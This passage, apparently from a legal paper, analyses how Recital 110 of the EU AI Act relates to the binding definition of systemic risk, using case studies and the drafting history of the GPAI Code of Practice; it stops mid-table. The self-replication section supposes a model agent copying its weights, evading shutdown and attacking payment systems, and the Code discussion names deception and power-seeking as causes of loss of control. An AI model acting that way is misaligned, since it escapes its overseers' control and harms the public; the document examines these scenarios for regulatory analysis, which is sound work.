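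The Court read the right to "meaningful information" in Article 15(1)(h) as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. It reasoned that a person cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding it. It did not add the missing item to Article 22(3).

The details of what the explanation had to contain also came from the article, not from recital 71. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer could not understand it and the information would not be "meaningful". The company did not have to disclose its whole algorithm, and it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

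### How far the comparison with Recital 110 goes

In all these cases, the Court took the test from the binding provision. Inclusion in a recital's list was evidence that an event or act qualified, but not proof. Unlisted events or acts could also qualify, as the cases on the bird and the credit score show. By the same reasoning, a risk listed in Recital 110 must still meet the definition in Article 3(65), and an unlisted risk that meets it can be systemic.

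A listing can still be important evidence. In *Airhelp*, the Court narrowed the example of strikes but left room for strikes by air traffic controllers. An interpretation under which a listed example could never apply would be hard to defend, because the legislature would have included the example for no purpose. A provider may therefore argue that its own model poses no systemic CBRN risk, but it would struggle to defend a reading of Article 3(65) under which no model could pose such a risk.

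The comparison has other weaknesses. The first is that the air passenger regulation did not define "extraordinary circumstances". Wilson and Pun (2026), in *EU261 at twenty-one*, observe that the Court often filled gaps in the regulation's text. In *Wallentin-Hermann*, the Court had to develop a test and seems to have used the list to develop it. The AI Act defines "systemic risk" in Article 3(65), so a judge has less need for Recital 110 and less freedom to build a new test from it.

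That makes it even less likely that a listing alone would be enough. If the Court could reject listed strikes under its own test, it can certainly reject a listed AI risk under conditions the legislature wrote. But the definition still needs interpretation, because words such as "specific" are undefined. For those words, the judges would be in much the same position as they were with "extraordinary" and "decision", and the examples could influence the answer.

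A more serious difficulty is that the airline cases concern an exception. The Court read "extraordinary circumstances" narrowly because passengers lose compensation whenever an event falls within that phrase. Under the AI Act, a broader reading of "systemic risk" gives the public more protection, so a provider cannot assume that the Court would be equally strict with the examples in Recital 110. *SCHUFA* is the better comparison because Article 22 of the GDPR also protects people, and the Court used the recital to support a broad reading of it.

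The Court's approach to lists can also help the stronger party. In *Pešková* and *Germanwings*, it extended the exception to unlisted events, which helped the airlines. The Court also has a reason for restraint under the AI Act, because the Commission can enforce Article 55 with fines, which need a clear legal basis. A broad reading of Article 3(65) is therefore possible but not certain.

The wording of the recitals differs too. In finding that recital 14 is only indicative, the Court relied on the recital's statement that extraordinary circumstances "may" occur in the listed cases. In Recital 110, the "include" in the first sentence is firmer than "may", and the "pay attention to" in the third is softer. A provider could therefore use *Wallentin-Hermann* more effectively against treating self-replication, which is in the third sentence, as a systemic risk than against treating major accidents,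 which are in the first, as one.

Finally, a court deciding a passenger's claim can find out why the airline cancelled the flight, but a provider has to assess systemic risks in advance, often before anyone knows what a new model will do. The provider may have to investigate a listed risk to find out whether that risk meets the definition. If it wrongly dismisses the risk, it may discover the mistake only when the harm occurs, whereas an airline that wrongly relies on a listed event pays compensation afterwards.

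## Testing the listed risks against the binding definition

The provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk has to decide which of the risks listed in Recital 110 it must assess under Article 55. Its answer depends on how it thinks the list relates to the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), and lawyers could argue for at least three views of that relationship.

### Three views of the list

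The simplest is the automatic view, on which every listed risk is a systemic risk. The argument runs:

1. The legislature wrote that systemic risks "include" the listed items.
2. Whatever a class includes belongs to that class.
3. When the legislature states what belongs to a class it has created, that settles the matter.

Each premise has a weakness. The word "include" occurs only in the recital's first sentence, so the argument does not cover CBRN risks, cyber capabilities or self-replication, which the legislature described only as needing attention. The rule about classes holds for individual members of a class but not for kinds of thing. Dangerous animals include snakes, yet most snakes are harmless. Similarly, systemic risks can include major accidents even if most accidents involving AI are too small to count. The last premise is weak because the legislature made its statement in a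 recital, which cannot add to Article 3(65), a binding definition that begins with "means".

On the strict view, a risk listed in Recital 110 is systemic only if it meets every condition in Article 3(65). This view assumes that the definition is complete, its conditions are cumulative, and a reader can apply them without the list.

The definition seems incomplete when the Commission designates a model. The Commission may designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, even if its capabilities are modest. On a literal reading of Article 3(65), such a model could not pose systemic risks, because none of its risks would be specific to high-impact capabilities, yet its provider would still have a duty to assess them. A court would probably avoid this result by reading the definition broadly for designated models. The problem justifies interpreting the definition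 with care, but not replacing it with the list in Recital 110.

One can also object that cumulative conditions exclude too much. The definition requires a significant impact on the Union market, and a stolen election might do little damage to trade. Hacker and colleagues would solve this by treating the market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, so that harm to rights is also harm to the market. They accept that the wording is not conclusive. But Article 3(65) requires a market impact "due to" harm to rights, and this requirement would add nothing if harm to rights were already a market impact.

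The strict view is weakest in assuming that a reader can do without the list, because the meanings of "specific" and "society as a whole" are not clear on their own.

On the gap-filling view, the list therefore matters only where the definition is unclear. This view assumes that clear words can be understood without the recital, that a reader can identify them before looking at it, and that the list helps with the rest. Petrić's study of the Court of Justice undermines the first two assumptions, since the Court often calls a text clear only after comparing it with the provisions around it. The third is only partly true. The list helps with "society as a whole" because it mentions democratic processes, but it does not mention specificity, the most disputed condition, so it can help there only indirectly.

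The strict and gap-filling views are compatible. The strict view is right about what decides whether a risk is systemic, and the gap-filling view is roughly right about when the list can help. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted by independent experts, takes the strict view, setting out the three conditions of Article 3(65) as the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk.

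### When is a risk "specific"?

Hacker and colleagues give the most detailed published analysis of the word "specific" in the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. They identify three ways to read it, and the reading they adopt determines whether many of the listed risks meet the definition.

On the category reading, the *kind* of risk must be one that only the most advanced models pose. Very few kinds of risk would qualify. Cyberattacks and discrimination would not, because older models can already help to write fraudulent emails and repeat stereotypes.

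On the level reading, the kind of risk need not be new, but the most advanced models must make it significantly greater. Hacker and colleagues base this on the Act's general definition of risk and on the recital's statement that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities". On this reading, a risk that is about the same in advanced and less advanced models is not systemic, however high it is.

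On the presence reading, a risk need only come from a capability that the most advanced models have, such as producing text, even if older models have it too. Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be this broad, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if producing text were enough. They also cite paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

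According to paragraph 34, a provider can contest the classification of its model by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. In paragraph 35, the Commission asks for evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results, and advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and expected use of tools.

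This rules out the presence reading. If producing text were a high-impact capability, every chatbot would have one, and no provider of a language model could make the argument that paragraph 34 allows. But the paragraphs are consistent with both the category reading and the level reading, because a weak model poses neither a kind of risk that only strong models can pose nor a risk at a level that only strong models reach. Hacker and colleagues are right that the Commission treats high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models. That does not mean the harm must also be specific to them, since a rare capability can make a common harm worse.

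Other official statements support different readings. In paragraph 5 of the guidelines, the European Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, not to their capabilities, which is closer to the category reading. The experts the Commission appointed to draft the Code's safety chapter asked it to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. None of these statements binds a court, as the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines, but it will base its enforcement on those guidelines.

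The words "increase with model capabilities" also support the level reading less strongly than Hacker and colleagues suggest, because a risk can increase steadily from the weakest model to the strongest without being specific to the strongest. Samwald and colleagues classed specificity as an essential characteristic and dependence on capabilities as a separate, "contributing" one.

The list provides a better argument for the level reading. Under the category reading, discriminatory content, false content, disinformation and harm to privacy would all fail to meet the definition, because older models can cause them all. The examples would then be pointless. The negotiators added the list after they had seen the word "specific", so they evidently did not think that it excluded such harms altogether. This doesn't prove that any particular case of discrimination is systemic.

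### Help with chemical and biological weapons

Of the listed risks, the easiest to fit into the definition is that a model could guide someone with little scientific training through producing a biological weapon. The harm would be to public health and public security, and an epidemic would clearly affect the market by closing businesses and borders.

Specificity is easier to show here than for most other risks. Simple models have long been able to repeat facts from a chemistry textbook, but a more capable model can identify what went wrong in an experiment and suggest what to try next. Hacker and colleagues use this illustration themselves, arguing that the risk is systemic if the most advanced models give an attacker significantly more help than older ones. The recital's example of lowered "barriers to entry" suggests much the same comparison, because it concerns how much easier the model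 makes the task.

The propagation condition is slightly harder to apply, because an attack does not travel along a value chain. Samwald and colleagues paraphrase the condition as requiring that the *impact* can be propagated, which fits a single attack badly. The wording of Article 3(65) can also mean that the *risk* can be propagated. That reading fits better, since every product built on the model could offer the same dangerous help.

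A provider might reply that its model refuses such requests. In paragraph 40 of its guidelines, the European Commission rejects existing or planned safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the regulated class, though they count later, when the provider shows how it has reduced the risk. Hacker and colleagues suggest instead that a model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose systemic risk at all. The Commission has the better argument, because Recital 110 lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, and a model that is safe only because of its guardrails still poses the risk that someone will remove them.

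The case could become harder over time. Under paragraph 38 of the guidelines, the level of capability that counts as high-impact changes as models improve. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". If cheap older models eventually gave attackers as much help as the best new ones, the danger would be greater, but on the level reading it would no longer be specific to the best models. A provider could then argue that its model added nothing. The recital gives a court some reason to reject that argument, because the legislature singled out weapons, but the wording of the definition would favour the provider.

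### Discriminatory output

Suppose recruitment companies use a leading model to rank applicants, and it gives lower scores to people with foreign-sounding names. This discrimination harms a fundamental right. As Hacker and colleagues point out, discrimination also distorts the market, because employers miss the best candidates and biased credit scoring keeps people from borrowing. Every recruitment product built on the model can have the same bias. Only the specificity condition is in doubt, since older and smaller models are biased too.

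The evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns models that are several generations old. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which larger models trained with human or AI feedback showed less of certain types of explicit bias, such as openly prejudiced statements. Jeong and colleagues (2024) found that bias depends heavily on the model and the context, and that larger models are not necessarily fairer. Implicit bias, which shows up in associations and choices, appears to have increased with size in Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models. Bai and colleagues (2025) also found biased associations in models that appeared unbiased when asked directly.

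Whether bias increases with capability therefore has to be asked separately for each kind of bias. A provider could reasonably conclude that subtle bias in decisions might be specific to the most capable models, but that crude insults no longer are, if they ever were. The recruitment example involves subtle bias, which a test that only asked the model for its opinions about foreigners would miss.

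Hacker and colleagues accept that the link between large-scale discrimination and capability is uncertain, but they still classify such discrimination as a systemic risk. Their main reason is that people trust the most advanced models more and use them in more places, so the same bias does more damage.

One objection is that this describes reach, not capability. Article 3(65) mentions reach only as a possible cause of the market impact, and Recital 110 names "model capabilities and model reach" separately. If wide use were enough to make a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, a popular but mediocre model would meet that condition. A partial answer is that companies let a model make real decisions because it is good enough to make them. Nobody would have let a weak model rank thousands of applicants from their full career histories. The extra harm therefore comes from capability when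 capability is the reason for the use, but not when a model is popular because it is free or built into a phone.

The European Commission has changed which risks it cites from Recital 110. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, cited the recital for weapons development, problems of control and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". A later edition, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, kept weapons and control but dropped discrimination and disinformation. Both editions give only examples, so the deletion does not rule out either harm, but it suggests that the Commission had become more cautious about citing the recital for harms that weaker models also cause.

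A provider therefore can't rule out discrimination as a type of systemic risk, because the legislature listed it and the level reading allows it to count as one. But the AI Office can't rely on the listing alone. It would have to show that the model's advanced capabilities make some identifiable form of discrimination significantly worse.

### False content from a model's mistakes

Models sometimes state false things with confidence, an error that researchers call hallucination. Hacker and colleagues report that error rates tend to fall as models grow and new generations replace old ones, which counts against hallucination meeting the definition. Chelli and colleagues (2024) tested how well chatbots find references for medical reviews and measured hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Those models date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures show the direction of change but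 not how often current models are wrong.

Fewer mistakes need not mean less harm, because a better model can make its mistakes more believable. It writes more fluently and may attach sources that look right but are misleading. One can set out the comparison as a simple product:

expected harm per answer = chance of an error × chance that someone acts on it × damage if they do

If the chance of an error falls from 40% to 29%, the product of the other two factors has to increase by about 38% to keep the expected harm the same, and by more to make the risk significantly greater. If the chance of an error fell to 4%, the product would have to increase tenfold to keep the expected harm the same.

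If people already acted on half of an older model's false answers, greater persuasiveness alone couldn't offset a tenfold fall in errors. Even if people acted on all of a newer model's false answers, that would only double the harm from a given number of errors. For total harm to rise, each error people acted on would also have to do more damage. That could happen if people who had used the model for homework began to trust it with medical treatment or the control of machinery.

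Hallucinations could therefore arguably be included, depending on how the model is used. Hacker and colleagues similarly see "a narrow road" at best. They regard this as a flaw in the Act, since hallucinations can damage public trust even if every new model makes fewer of them. Article 9 covers some of the problem by requiring risk management for high-risk AI systems, but many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk.

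Recital 110 lists "false" content, but this does little to bring a model's accidental errors within the binding definition of systemic risk, because the recital covers only false content that spreads. Deliberate deception is easier to fit into the definition. A model that becomes better at persuading people directly helps anyone who wants to spread falsehoods, and reducing its accidental errors does nothing to stop them. A provider should therefore assess accidental errors and deliberate deception separately.

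Hacker and colleagues overstate the Code's position when they say it recognises hallucinations as a potential systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues list the tendency to hallucinate among potential *sources* of systemic risk, so the provider has to work out what harm it could cause.

### Self-replication

To apply Article 3(65) to self-replication, a provider first has to identify what harm self-replication could cause, because Recital 110 doesn't specify one. For example, a model working as a software agent might copy its weights to rented servers, keep running after the company shuts down the original, and use the copies to attack payment systems.

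That account includes several conditions that the recital omits. The model must be able to copy itself, have a reason to do so (an instruction or a tendency of its own), and have access to passwords, money and computers. The risk is complete only if the copies then do something harmful.

Copying itself is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, and the models that reproduced in Hintze's experiments were tiny. The ability to get past a company's security, obtain servers without help and stay hidden from people looking for the copies might be specific to them. A test in which a model copies a file when told to would show almost nothing about that ability, while one with realistic obstacles would show much more.

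The propagation condition raises a different difficulty. An escaped copy is outside the value chain because nobody has supplied it to a customer, so a provider could argue that the risk spreads outside the chain and fails the definition. This argument is not very persuasive. Many companies may build agents on the same model, and it could escape from any of their products, so the risk does spread along the chain before any copy leaves it.

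A listed risk that does not meet the full definition can still matter under Article 55(1)(b), because the provider must assess possible systemic risks "including their sources". Samwald and colleagues treat self-replication as such a source, listing it as a capability from which systemic risk can arise and as one possible route to loss of control. This gives the recital's mention of self-replication a sensible legal role, since a provider must find out whether its model could replicate in a way that contributes to serious harm but does not have to treat every act of copying as a systemic risk.

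### ESM3: from the risk back to the model

All four cases assume that the AI model is general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, a paper from May 2026, uses Recital 110 to support an argument about which models count as general-purpose.

A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest, which helps scientists design new proteins. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and anyone can download it. The 7 billion and 98 billion parameter versions are available only through the developer's service, which filters dangerous requests.

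The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. These ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on experiments. The paper also cites Peppin and colleagues (2025), who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

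The paper's legal argument starts with Article 3(63), which requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but does not make clear whether many tasks within biology are enough. Recital 98 supports classifying ESM3 as a general-purpose model, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general. Recital 99 is less helpful, since its typical examples produce text, audio, images or video. The paper then cites the CBRN passage in Recital 110 as evidence that the legislature was thinking beyond models of human language, and argues that limiting the rules to such models would frustrate their purpose.

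The paper concludes, however, that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, mainly because of the Commission's guidelines. Under paragraph 17 of the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission also cites a model trained only on weather patterns or physical systems as an example of one outside the rules. The paper proposes that the Commission designate ESM3 or revise the guidelines, that the legislature amend the Act, or that the EU use other laws, such as its controls on exports with military uses.

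The inference from Recital 110 is the weak step. Chatbots can also lower barriers to weapons development by explaining difficult laboratory work to people who lack training, so the legislature could have written the whole CBRN passage with only chatbots in mind. More importantly, the recital describes only the dangers of models that already qualify as general-purpose, so posing one of those dangers does not show that a model qualifies. A specialised program for designing nerve agents might be extremely dangerous and still perform only one task.

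The paper also appears to be wrong in attributing 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version, which would put the freely available model well above the Commission's threshold. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives 10^24 for the large version. A common rule of thumb, six operations for each parameter and each unit of training data, supports Hopkins. With the 771 billion units that the paper reports, one pass through the data takes about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for the small model and 4.5 × 10^23 for the large one. The small model would need more than fifteen passes to reach the threshold. This model, the paper's main concern because anyone can run it, therefore probably fails both parts of the Commission's usual test.

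Hopkins offers two other routes for biological models. The first, treating protein sequences as a "language" under paragraph 17, is ingenious but hard to reconcile with paragraph 19, where the Commission explains that it chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The second, paragraph 20, is more promising. It treats a model that fails the usual test as general-purpose if, exceptionally, the model shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The argument then rests, as it should, on the wording of Article 3(63).

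Annex XIII supports this route better than Recital 110 does. The annex is binding, and its criteria for designating a general-purpose model as having systemic risk include the types of inputs and outputs, with "biological sequences" as an example. This shows that working with biological data does not in itself disqualify a model. The evidence is not conclusive, because the legislature may have had in mind a language model that can also read DNA.

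The same criterion refers to thresholds for high-impact capabilities "for each modality", meaning each kind of data. If models are compared with others that handle the same kind of data, a leading protein model might meet the threshold. This answers another objection to including ESM3, that a model which cannot write an email can hardly match the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3's training used less than 10^25 operations, so it would still need a designation from the Commission, which is possible only if the model is general-purpose.

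Whether the argument for ESM3 clarifies the law or extends it depends on which text it relies on. Arguing that protein design, structure prediction and the analysis of mutations are "distinct tasks" clarifies a vague phrase, and Recital 98 and Annex XIII can properly support that reading. Arguing that ESM3 must qualify because Recital 110 mentions biological weapons would extend Article 3(63). It would use a recital about a different term, systemic risk, to add danger as a criterion to a definition that contains only generality, competence and the possibility of integration into other products.

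## How the catalogue was turned into working lists of risks

Recital 110 lists more dangers than any company could test for at once, and it does not rank them. From late 2024, anyone who wanted to act on it had to choose among its examples, and the resulting lists differed. An expert survey included harmful bias but not loss of control. The Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, eventually included loss of control and largely left out harmful bias.

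### Two studies from November 2024

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) studied how academics describe systemic risks from AI in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They drew their search terms partly from the Act, including the examples in Recital 110, and tested two versions of the search in May 2024. About 25% of the results they checked from the better version were relevant, compared with 13% from the other. Starting from 1,781 documents, three reviewers independently screened titles and abstracts and kept 86.

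The result was a taxonomy of 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. Categories such as control, discrimination and democracy match items in the recital. Others, including environmental damage, harm to animals, concentration of power and irreversible social change, go well beyond it.

The recital had limited influence on the search. The listed terms nearly all describe the size of a harm, such as "catastrophic risk" or "societal harm", and none names a particular danger such as self-replication. The taxonomy also cannot show which risks meet the binding definition in Article 3(65). Uuk and colleagues quoted that definition but took it to mean large-scale risks to society, and did not check whether each risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. They also recorded what the literature contained without judging whether it was plausible.

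Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, needed a list short enough for a questionnaire, so they took four risks from the Act: disruptions of critical sectors, negative effects on democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 safety measures would reduce these risks. Depending on the risk, 70% to 86% agreed that a risk assessment before release would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed about independent audits before release.

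The experts did not rank the four risks, so the survey is not evidence that they worried more about bias than about loss of control. Only 8% of them worked in industry, and the questions assumed that the law would require each measure and that companies would carry it out well. But the survey shows that the experts expected model providers to be able to do something about discrimination, a point that was disputed a few months later.

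### The first two drafts of the Code

The AI Office chose independent experts to write the Code. They received 427 submissions before they started, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment, which had to produce the list of systemic risks.

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19*. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists its six systemic risks:

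- cyberattacks
- CBRN risks
- discrimination on a large scale
- manipulating or persuading people
- loss of control
- using models to automate AI research

A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice* explains that signatories would have had to base their risk assessment and mitigation on the draft's taxonomy. Discrimination was therefore on the compulsory list at first. According to DLA Piper, the drafters also suggested that there might be other systemic risks, such as risks to public health.

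*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, divided the risks into two tiers. Signatories would commit to treating five risks as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN risks, large-scale harmful manipulation, "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and loss of human oversight. The last of these now included automated AI research.

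The drafters kept discrimination on the compulsory list but narrowed it. It had to be both illegal and large-scale, and it excluded intentional misuse of a model and the lawful exercise of free expression. The examples were automated decisions that affect large numbers of people, and models that pass on discriminatory patterns to the many products built on them.

The lower tier contained "additional risks for consideration", including major accidents, interference with critical infrastructure, privacy infringements and the spread of illegal content. Signatories had to consider these when they looked for further systemic risks, but did not have to treat them as systemic.

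Discrimination did not become an optional risk in this draft, although some later accounts say it did. The mistake is easy to make because the lower tier also mentioned harm from "model malfunction or bias".

The drafters also put model capabilities in a separate list of *sources* of risk, explaining that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". They included self-replication in this list, along with long-term planning and the ability to train other models. This separation clearly improved on Recital 110, which mixes capabilities with harms.

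They were unusually open about how they had chosen the five compulsory risks. They started from the conditions in Article 3(65) and then considered whether a risk could develop quickly, spread from one part of society to another, be hard to reverse, or give a few people a disproportionate effect. Finally, they looked at three practical matters:

1. Major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk.
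2. A model provider can meaningfully assess it, or could develop a way to do so.
3. Existing work has shown that aspects of it can be assessed.

International recognition can't explain why privacy ended up in the lower tier, because the recital's items on bias, disinformation and privacy come from the G7 code of conduct, the first framework the drafters named. The other two practical considerations are more likely explanations. A company can test before release whether its model explains how to make a nerve agent, but how much a model harms privacy depends heavily on what other companies build with it.

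Those considerations are sensible for deciding where a voluntary code should start, but they are not part of the legal definition. A risk that nobody can yet measure may still be systemic under Article 3(65).

In a box in the draft Code, the AI Office pointed out that all providers need the same interpretation of "systemic risk", whether or not they sign the Code. It said parts of the list might therefore "ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines, but the list stayed in the Code.

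### The third draft makes discrimination optional

According to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, along with privacy, in the third draft, which the Commission released on 11 March 2025.

The new commitment on identifying risks also gave providers more discretion. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), signatories would commit to "selecting" the systemic risks that were "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". According to the preamble, gaps in the Code did not absolve providers of responsibility for assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

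The drafters gave two reasons for the change, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critical response from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology. They thought that the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and other parts of the AI Act were better suited to these risks. They also read Article 3(65) as requiring a compulsory risk to arise from high-impact capabilities.

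CDT objected that this reading excluded risks the Act had already recognised, since Recital 110 refers to international work on harmful bias, discrimination and privacy. It also cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. The second argument is weak because the 2026 edition states that it uses the term differently from the EU.

Other groups, worried about children, sent a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), to the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. They protested that the draft had also relegated the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to an appendix, where measures against them were voluntary.

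### The negotiators' letter

Eight people who had negotiated the Act also criticised the Commission, in a letter to Virkkunen on 25 March 2025. They included Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during Spain's presidency. The others came from four of Parliament's political groups, including the conservatives and the liberals.

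Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers objected to making mandatory duties "entirely voluntary" and called the effect "dangerous, undemocratic". The duties included testing models for large-scale discrimination and the spread of disinformation. According to Fortune, US companies had recently increased their lobbying against parts of the Act, and the lawmakers feared that the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration.

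The letter made a legal argument as well as a political one. It cited Recital 110 and pointed out that Article 3(65) itself mentions fundamental rights. It argued that the Act uses advanced capabilities to select which models to regulate, and that the provider of a selected model must then assess all the systemic risks it poses, with no further test of their severity, much as large platforms must under the DSA. It accused the drafters of confusing these two steps.

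This goes too far. The definition of systemic risk itself includes the condition that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, so the drafters did not import it from the rules on selecting models. The letter quoted the interests that the definition protects but left out this condition. The comparison with the DSA does not support the argument either, because, as Hacker and colleagues observe, that law does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced platforms.

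A court would give little weight to the negotiators' own account of what they had intended. In *Antonissen*, the Court of Justice refused to rely on a declaration that was not reflected in the legislation. The recital was stronger evidence for the negotiators because the legislature published it with the Act and it mentions discrimination twice.

They also cited case law under which only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject. The Code is voluntary and can't narrow the definition, though this would be a serious objection to a binding measure that did. The real danger was that providers and officials would treat the Code's list as if it were the law.

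### How good was the drafters' reply?

The drafters were right that the definition of systemic risk requires a link to high-impact capabilities. But some forms of discrimination may well have that link, and an optional list would have let a provider skip looking for them.

Their argument about other laws was weaker, because Article 55 contains no exception for risks that another law covers. Where the legislature wanted to avoid duplication, it said so expressly, as in Recital 118, which, as Hacker and colleagues explain, concerns models built into very large platforms and search engines. The AI Act's corresponding duties for these models "should be presumed to be fulfilled" by risk management under the DSA, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover. A recruitment company that uses a model to rank applicants is not a very large platform, so this presumption would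 not help the model's supplier.

Other laws also tend to place duties on whoever uses the model, such as an employer or a bank, which can stop using a biased model but usually can't retrain it. The 2024 survey suggests that experts saw a role for the model's developer too. The argument weakened further in 2026, when the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which cover many such uses.

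*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, instead complained that parts of the draft went "beyond AI Act requirements" and would use up limited risk management resources without clear benefits. Every compulsory risk does need its own tests and specialists. That is a reason to keep tests proportionate to the risk, as Article 56 requires, but it doesn't show that discrimination falls outside the definition of systemic risk.

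Hacker and colleagues describe a wider underlying disagreement. One side wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme dangers to society, while the other wanted it to give equal attention to harms to fundamental rights. Those harms may be more likely and already affect vulnerable people, but they make a provider's costs harder to predict.

### How the final Code finds risks

The final text, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), came out on 10 July and was a compromise. Discrimination did not return to the list of risks that every signatory must assess, but signatories must consider it when they search for other risks.

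The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in the third draft. Recital 110 appears next to Article 55(1) under the heading "legal text" at the start of the commitment on identifying risks. That label shows how closely the drafters connected the recital to the article, but it does not make the recital binding.

Measure 2.1 sets out how a signatory must identify systemic risks:

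1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It starts from the types of risk in Appendix 1.1 and takes into account other information, such as past incidents, near misses and warnings from the AI Office.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk, using Appendices 1.2 and 1.3.
3. It decides which of these are systemic risks stemming from its model.
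4. It adds the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4, whatever the search has found.

The five types of risk in Appendix 1.1 come directly from the definition in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix then gives a longer list of examples, which signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own list. The examples cover non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

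Under this wording, a signatory may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, but it must consider the question. This addresses much of the letter's complaint, although it is weaker than the second draft, which treated large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk from the outset.

Appendix 1.2 contains the characteristics that help a signatory decide. The three essential ones repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). The other six only contribute to the assessment:

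- The risk increases with the model's capabilities.
- It increases with the model's reach.
- It can develop faster than people can respond.
- It can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage.

The first two come almost word for word from the second sentence of Recital 110, and the chain reaction comes from the end of the third. The six describe an engineered epidemic very well. They fit discrimination in hiring less well, because it usually builds up slowly and has no single trigger, though a biased update to a popular model might be one. A risk can be systemic without having all six characteristics, and the Code does not require signatories to count them. A signatory that merely counted them would tend to rank sudden disasters above gradual harms.

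Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, ten "propensities" (tendencies in a model's behaviour) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools or the number of users. One capability is new since the second draft: "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". This entry is odd because it describes a result rather than something a model can do, but it is useful in practice because it connects fundamental rights to capabilities, as the drafters had demanded in March.

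### The four specified risks

The risks in Appendix 1.4 are the ones a signatory must always assess.

*CBRN* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents. It includes the risk that a model makes such weapons significantly easier to obtain or use, or significantly more harmful.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Self-replication appears here as one possible cause, along with deception and the pursuit of power.

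*Cyber offence* is limited to large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so routine help with a fraudulent email would not qualify.

*Harmful manipulation* means strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It covers persuasion as well as deception, so it includes campaigns that rely on true statements, which the recital's item on disinformation does not.

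All of these descriptions except the one for loss of control refer to models that "significantly" lower barriers or increase abilities. This fits the level reading of "specific" in Article 3(65).

The Code therefore uses two methods. A signatory must accept that the four specified risks are systemic, even if, for example, its model is no more persuasive than older ones. For every other risk, the signatory applies the conditions in the definition of systemic risk. The Code may therefore demand more than Article 55 does on manipulation, while leaving more room for dispute over discrimination.

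### Where each item of the recital went

The table shows whether each example in the first and third sentences of Recital 110 is covered by the four specified risks. "Yes" means the example is one of the four. "In part" means one or more of the four cover some cases of it. "If identified" means a signatory has to assess it fully only if the signatory's own search identifies it as a systemic risk.

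| Item in Recital 110 | Must every signatory assess it? | Other places in the Code |
|---|---|---|
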